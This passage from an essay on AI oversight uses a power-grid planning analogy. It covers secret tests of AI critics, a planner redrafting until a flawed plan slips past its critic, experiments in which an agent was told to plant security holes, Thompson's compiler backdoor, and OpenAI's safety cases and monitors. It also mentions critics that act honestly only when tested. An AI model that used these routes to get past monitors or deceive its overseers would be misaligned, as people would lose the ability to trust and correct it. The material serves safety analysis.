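- **Secrecy.** Robinson mustn't know what Friday's instruction was. A critic may recognise a test, and the planner could put a hidden mark in its own plans to show that they are real. Rahman concedes that his contract breaks down if Friday tells Robinson the instruction and Robinson uses it.
- **Realistic tests.** When Ann takes $50, the till looks just as it would after a theft. A planted flaw may look nothing like a superhuman planner's mistake.
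- **Rare real faults.** If a thief robs the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting it honestly. This hardly matters in the model, because the contract deters the workers from misbehaving. Planners make honest mistakes, so engineers would also have to reward critics for real flaws that the engineers can confirm.
- **Ability.** Robinson learns the truth whenever he looks. A critic can examine the relay settings with great effort and still not understand them.
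- **A wish to be paid.** Robinson wants money, but a critic may not want what its training rewarded.

Secret tests therefore work well against laziness, as long as they stay secret, but poorly against ignorance or hidden aims. Adding more guardians may not help. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considers a chain of guardians without ethical motives, where each watches the next and neighbours can make corrupt deals to avoid punishment. He concludes that if rewards and punishments are limited, "no one" will guard the guardians. The remaining option is to rely on Hurwicz's ethically motivated intervenors, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell an honest AI critic from one that behaves honestly only when tested.

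### A planner that keeps trying

Even when their tests are realistic, secret and numerous, the engineers could misjudge the approved plans if they rely on the miss rate. Suppose the planner draws up 1,000 flawed plans, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that the critic stops all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so at least one almost certainly passes. This could happen without any dishonesty if the planner just revises each rejected plan until the critic stops objecting.

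A critic with a low miss rate can still approve mostly flawed plans. Suppose the critic misses 1% of flawed drafts, exactly as engineers measured, and passes every sound one. If only one in 1,000 of the planner's drafts is sound and the planner submits drafts until one passes, the approved plan will be flawed about 91% of the time. Random redrafting will help the planner less if the critic reliably catches whole categories of flaw, but a planner that learns from each rejection can do better than random.

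The government could limit the number of submissions. A planner that produces only flawed plans would get at least one past the critic about 5% of the time in five attempts, compared with 63% in 100. But the limit would offer little protection if the planner could practise privately against a copy of the critic or a similar model. Engineers could also keep one critic for the final decision and never show its objections to the planner. The planner would lose some useful advice about real faults, but would find it much harder to learn what that critic misses.

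### Adjusting caution as results come in

Instead of relying on tests done beforehand, engineers can let a system become more or less cautious as they see the results of its decisions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, designed for AI agents that make many decisions in sequence. At each step the agent has several possible actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing, and gives each one a score *U* for usefulness. Weaker AI overseers also score every action. An action's penalty, Δ, is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest value of

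*U* − λΔ,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. It then observes the harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the target rate of harm, and η controls the size of each adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful result and slightly less cautious after a harmless one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over *T* decisions is at most

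α + (*C* + 1)/*T*,

where *C* is the number of full-sized adjustments between the starting level of caution and the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If *C* is 10 and the target is 5%, the limit is 16% after 100 decisions and about 6% after 1,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. The overseers don't have to be good either, as long as their scores separate every other action from the fallback at least slightly, because poor overseers only make the system choose the fallback more often. What the proof does require is that the fallback causes no harm and that the system observes the harm from each decision, although it can tolerate limited delays and some random error.

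In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security hole in the most thorough fix. The quickest fix was the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing four random files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fix had a security hole | Problems solved |
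|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm near or below its target, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Randomly picking the thorough fix for one problem in 11 and using the fallback for the rest would also choose a fix with a security hole about 5% of the time, and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The method with ten overseers solved 14.3%, or two or three more problems out of 300.

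The second experiment used text-based games with ethical choices. In one game, a target of 10% led to violations on 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% without oversight. But the measure of harm came from the same model that played the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged in separate calls what counted as a violation.

The grid plan doesn't meet the two main requirements. The fallback, keeping the old grid, may also fail, and engineers may not see the harm from the relay settings until a cold evening 20 years later. Overman and Bayati say the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method would be more useful for routine maintenance on the finished grid, where engineers make thousands of small decisions and usually see a mistake within days.

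## Whether moving trust to simpler systems is progress

Even after thousands of tests, the government relies on a critic that nobody has fully verified. A common defence is that the critic can at least be much simpler than the planner. Whether that helps depends partly on what "simpler" means, because a critic can be simple in one way and complicated in another.

### Four meanings of "simpler"

| Meaning | Why it could justify trust | Why it may not be enough |
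|---|---|---|
| Fewer parts | People can examine all of it | Engineers could print out a network with 5,000 parameters and still not know how it reaches a verdict |
| Less capable | It may be too weak to plan a deception | It may also be too weak to find the relay flaw |
| Narrower training | It has had less chance to acquire other aims | A large network trained only on relay records is still opaque |
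| Better understood | People can predict when it will be wrong | The best-understood checkers answer only some of the questions a plan raises |

A simpler system may be smaller, less capable, narrower or better understood, but these properties don't always go together. A grid simulator may have a million lines of code, but engineers chose its equations and know roughly where they stop being accurate. A small language model is less capable than a leading one, yet its makers understand its internal workings hardly any better. A chess program does only one thing and still beats every human player.

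Made-up figures can illustrate the trade-off between a critic's ability and its honesty. They assume that a dishonest critic passes every harmful plan.

| Critic | Chance that it is dishonest | Harmful plans missed if honest | Harmful plans missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Large | 30% | 5% | 34% |

The medium critic is the best of these. But if the large critic had only a 10% chance of being dishonest, it would miss about 15% overall and be the best choice. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers several kinds of safety argument, including that a model is safe because it is unable to scheme. It acknowledges that many of the assumptions behind these arguments had not been confidently shown to hold.

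### Thompson's compiler

Computer security has a precedent for trusting a complicated system through a simpler one. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run. Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler could make it unsafe to rely on reading source code.

Thompson first described altering a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. The password program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the alteration. He therefore added a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a compiler's source code. He could then delete both from the source code, because the altered compiler would turn the clean source code into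 another altered compiler. A person could read all the source code of both programs without finding anything wrong.

The attack matters for any checker that people trust because it is short. Engineers may have read all 500 lines of a program that tests relay settings, but their computer runs the machine code compiled from those lines. Whether they can trust that code also depends on the compiler, and on the compiler used to build it.

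In 2005, David A. Wheeler published an answer called diverse double-compiling. To check a compiler they suspect, A, engineers need its source code and a second compiler, B, from an unrelated supplier.

1. They use B to translate A's source code. The result, X, should behave as that source code says, although its machine code will look different from A's because B translates in its own way.
2. They use X to translate A's source code again, which produces Y.
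3. They compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of its own source code, X and A follow the same instructions, so each should turn that source code into the same machine code, and Y will then match A. If A contains Thompson's alterations and B doesn't, Y will be clean and will differ from A. The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. A match shows only that the source code accurately describes A, so people still have to read the source code for faults.

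Compiler B can be slow and old, and can even contain a backdoor of its own, as long as it translates this one program correctly. Before the test, the engineers had to assume that nobody had corrupted A. Now they only have to assume that nobody corrupted A and B in matching ways. They haven't verified this either, but it is a much less demanding assumption.

### Shrinking the trusted base

Security engineers also try to reduce how much has to work correctly. In many operating systems, the software that runs the printer or network card has full access to the machine, so a mistake in any of it can break every security guarantee. A microkernel design moves most of that software outside the protected core. The core may then be thousands of lines long instead of millions, so people can examine it far more thoroughly. Similarly, a mathematician who doesn't trust the source of a proof can rely on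 a small proof-checking program instead.

An engineer who commented on *Godzilla Strategies* listed similar arrangements in safety-critical machines. One program may calculate an optimal path by methods that are hard to explain, while a second program, written almost like a list of plain-English requirements, checks the result. A complicated system may run a machine while a tiny microprocessor on the main power line does nothing except cut the power if something goes wrong. Many processors have a "watchdog", a separate circuit that resets them when they stop responding.

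Another commenter would rather avoid needing the safeguard. He wanted a nuclear reactor whose reaction depends on the water flowing through it, rather than one with a backup system that shuts it down when the flow stops. Similarly, a rule could require planners to leave enough spare capacity that the loss of one line can't overload the next, so a critic would have less to judge.

A system with fewer trusted components can be riskier, though. If ten short programs must all work and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one is seriously faulty is about 1%. A government that replaced all ten with one language model might describe its trusted base as smaller, but if the model had a 5% chance of a serious fault, the risk would be five times as high.

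### Where the security analogy breaks

Thompson's attack carries over to AI more easily than Wheeler's remedy does. A company that trains a new critic on an old critic's verdicts may use correct training code and still pass on the old critic's blind spots or dishonesty. Reading the code wouldn't reveal either problem, just as reading clean source code doesn't reveal Thompson's backdoor.

Wheeler's comparison works because A's source code determines exactly what the right output is. The training code for a critic doesn't specify what the finished network will do. If two companies train critics separately, the critics' parameters and some of their verdicts will differ even if both are honest. Engineers can compare the verdicts on the same plans, but a disagreement doesn't show that either critic is corrupt, and agreement may come from a shared error.

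The protected core of an operating system also enforces rules that people can write down, such as which program may use which part of memory, but nobody can write a complete rule for telling safe power grids from unsafe ones. The government can move calculations of line currents into a small program, but someone or something outside that program must still judge whether those calculations cover every danger.

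Another commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* explained a further limitation of the engineer's examples. Ordinary reliability engineering assumes that failures are random and mostly independent. Suppose a computer sends the numbers 3, 5 and 8 with their total, 16. If interference changes the 5 to a 6, the total no longer matches and the receiver notices. But a person who wants to deceive the receiver can also change the total to 17. Preventing this deception requires a cryptographic signature that the person can't forge. Similarly, a vote among three computers guards against a random fault in one of them but not against three dishonest computers. The commenter thinks AI alignment resembles security against a very capable opponent, where things happen that looked impossible when someone multiplied the probabilities.

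A third commenter accepted the comparison but thought security was less hopeless than people often claim. He argued that security professionals have incentives to exaggerate the difficulty and tend to forget the attacks that never happened. He also argued that partial successes matter. Wheeler's method partly supports him, because it makes a deliberate attack much harder without ruling it out. But Wheeler could specify exactly what an attacker would have to corrupt, whereas nobody can yet do that for a language model.

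### How a useful checker can raise the risk

A checker can reduce risk even if people don't fully understand it. Let *h* be the share of proposed plans that are harmful, *m* the checker's miss rate and *f* the share of sound plans it wrongly rejects. The share of approved plans that are harmful is then

*hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose the government considers 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and the checker catches 90% of the harmful plans but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The checker then passes 10 harmful plans and 855 sound ones, so about 1.2% of approved plans are harmful.

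If there is also a 20% chance that the checker passes every harmful plan, because it is dishonest or badly mistaken, the expected number of harmful plans it passes rises from 10 to 28 (80% of 10 plus 20% of 100). A government that approved plans without a checker would still do worse.

| Situation | Harmful plans approved | Sound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
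| No checker | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Checker works as measured | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 20% chance that it passes every harmful plan | 28 on average | 855 | 3.2% |
| The same checker, but 40% of the plans are harmful | 112 on average | 570 | 16% |

The last row shows what happens if the checker makes people bolder. The government might start to consider plans it would once have dismissed as too strange or ambitious, so that 40% of proposals are harmful. Although the checker is as good as before, an approved plan is now more likely to be harmful than one approved without a checker, as in the first row.

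With this checker, the advantage disappears once more than about 27% of proposed plans are harmful. If the government could be certain that the checker worked as measured, the threshold would be about 51%. Better evidence about the checker therefore lets people consider riskier plans without making their approvals more dangerous, but overconfidence can cancel the benefit. A government could protect itself by deciding which kinds of plan to consider before it sees how good the critic appears to be.

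### Wentworth's unrecoverable errors

In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth argues that schemes relying on AI overseers or debaters are brittle because people can't notice those systems' errors. He argues that something nobody foresaw will go wrong and people won't be able to recover. He applies the same reasoning to a partly aligned system that helps build a misaligned successor. In his view, people have no better test for the successor, because they would already have used it on the first system.

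The main reply was the data storage engineer's proposal for an overseer that can only signal for a shutdown. If it fails to send the signal, people still have their other precautions. If it succeeds, they may be able to find out what went wrong and fix it, so the error *is* recoverable. He also disputed the argument about successors, arguing that the first system may be aligned but not very competent while its successor is competent but misaligned. A test that the first system passes could then still expose the second.

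Another commenter put the reply as a calculation. A disaster requires both a failure by the main system and a failure by its checker to stop it, so

P(disaster) = P(main system fails) × P(checker fails, given that the main system fails).

The checker may miss many of the main system's failures if both systems make the same mistakes. But adding a checker can't make the overall risk higher than it would be with the main system alone, as long as the checker can't cause harm in other ways and people don't take greater risks because of it.

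A checker that can only stop plans can still do some harm. Stopping crews halfway through switching a city to the new grid could be worse than letting them finish. Repeated vetoes can also give a checker a lot of influence. If the planner offers 64 versions of the relay settings and the checker vetoes 63, the checker has in effect chosen the settings. Requiring the checker to name a testable fault with each veto would also limit this influence. The data storage engineer added that developers who keep retraining a system after each shutdown may only teach it to avoid detection.

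Wentworth answered that he mostly objected to plans whose *main* way of achieving safety is to use one AI to save people from another. With excellent tools for understanding the inside of a network, such a plan might work, or at least fail in ways that people could detect in advance. But he thought the tools would then provide nearly all the safety, and the additional AI might make things worse by adding complexity. When someone asked why an overseer wouldn't still be better than nothing, he said the fair comparison was with the realistic case in which the clever scheme had already failed.

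A commenter objected that this considers only the worst case. They argued that a scheme should be judged by how likely it is to fail, and that adding an overseer could improve the average outcome even if the worst outcome stayed as bad. The approval calculation supports this objection when the proposals stay the same, since a checker with a 20% chance of being useless still reduces the share of harmful approvals from 10% to 3.2%. A checker can therefore be useful even when errors are unrecoverable. The engineer dismissed overconfidence as a second-order risk, but in the last row of the table it is large enough to decide the matter.

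Companies already use checkers whose main power is to interrupt. OpenAI has described a monitor that can pause a model during a long session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. The company tested it by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. That is encouraging, but replaying known misbehaviour doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a kind that nobody had recognised.

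In its own research, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The pause rule helps only when the monitor raises an alert, so it doesn't change how often the monitor misses a problem.

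### What each side would count as progress

The two sides partly use different standards. The engineers who replied to Wentworth count a lower probability of disaster as progress. People who design secure computers look for a smaller trusted base. Wentworth wants trust to rest on knowledge of how the system works. In the comments, he argued that clever methods of control leave people with ways to recover from errors only if they understand what they are controlling.

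A change can meet one standard and fail another. Adding nine different language models as critics may lower the risk while making the trusted base larger and no easier to understand. Replacing them with a short proof checker would shrink the base, but the risk could rise if the engineers wrote the specification badly. A perfectly understood program that checks whether two crews are assigned the same truck on the same day gives the government verified trust but doesn't reduce the risk of a blackout.

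For people who live with the new grid, progress means lower risk. The engineers can't measure the risk of a rare disaster in a new kind of plan, so claims that a critic lowers it usually rest on tests that use more familiar flaws. A smaller trusted base that people understand gives them a reason to expect lower risk, provided it still covers the dangerous parts of the plan. Moving trust from the planner to a well-understood simulator is therefore progress. Moving it to a small language model that is less capable and no better understood may also help, but the government would have much weaker grounds for saying so.

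### OpenAI's safety cases

People need to know what an approval still depends on, whichever standard they prefer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for applying safety cases to its own models. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

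In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing describes how the company would review such a document. A member of another team looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs.

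The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that AI agents would help people clean up the training data, and that automated graders wouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. The table lists some of these safeguards alongside what an approval would still depend on.

| Part of the case | Safeguard in the guidelines | What people would still have to trust |
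|---|---|---|
| Training data | AI agents and people look for faulty tasks | That the agents report the faults that people would miss |
| Containment | Repeated attempts to break out, using models from the training runs | That those models tried hard and found the important gaps |
| Records | Storage that nobody can alter afterwards | That the system recorded everything relevant |
| Monitoring | Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time | That the monitor raises the alert |
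| Approval | A written dissent and individual vetoes | The judgement and independence of the people involved |

Unalterable storage and a timer that pauses training are simple in all four senses, but the agents that review the data are not. AI may also take over more of this work. In August, OpenAI said it expected models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. That could lower the risk, but it would also add poorly understood systems to the trusted base.

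OpenAI's later paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. This moves trust from a model's aims, which nobody can inspect directly, to barriers that engineers designed. But the attack on Hugging Face had shown that sandboxes alone were not enough. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them, so its confidence in the sandboxes depends partly on systems more complicated than the sandboxes themselves.

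Listing what must still be trusted doesn't prove that the list is complete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines and thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full. But he worried about the habit of enumerating risks and doubted that all the listed measures together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if it was prevented. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they include no procedure for approving a finished model's plans.

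The issue in the last row of the table became the subject of a public dispute within days. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is an essential safety mechanism, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's reply that they had broken rules on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. Whichever side is right, a written dissent offers little protection if its author is afraid to be frank.

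Outside assessors can test some of these claims. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their work is meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The public would then be trusting Apollo as well as OpenAI, but about four stated claims instead of a general assurance.

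OpenAI's leaders have also proposed limiting how far the most capable systems get ahead of people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their argument that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. In the grid review, a limit like this would make the planner easier to check instead of making the critic stronger. It might also rule out a planner that could find settings no engineer would think of.
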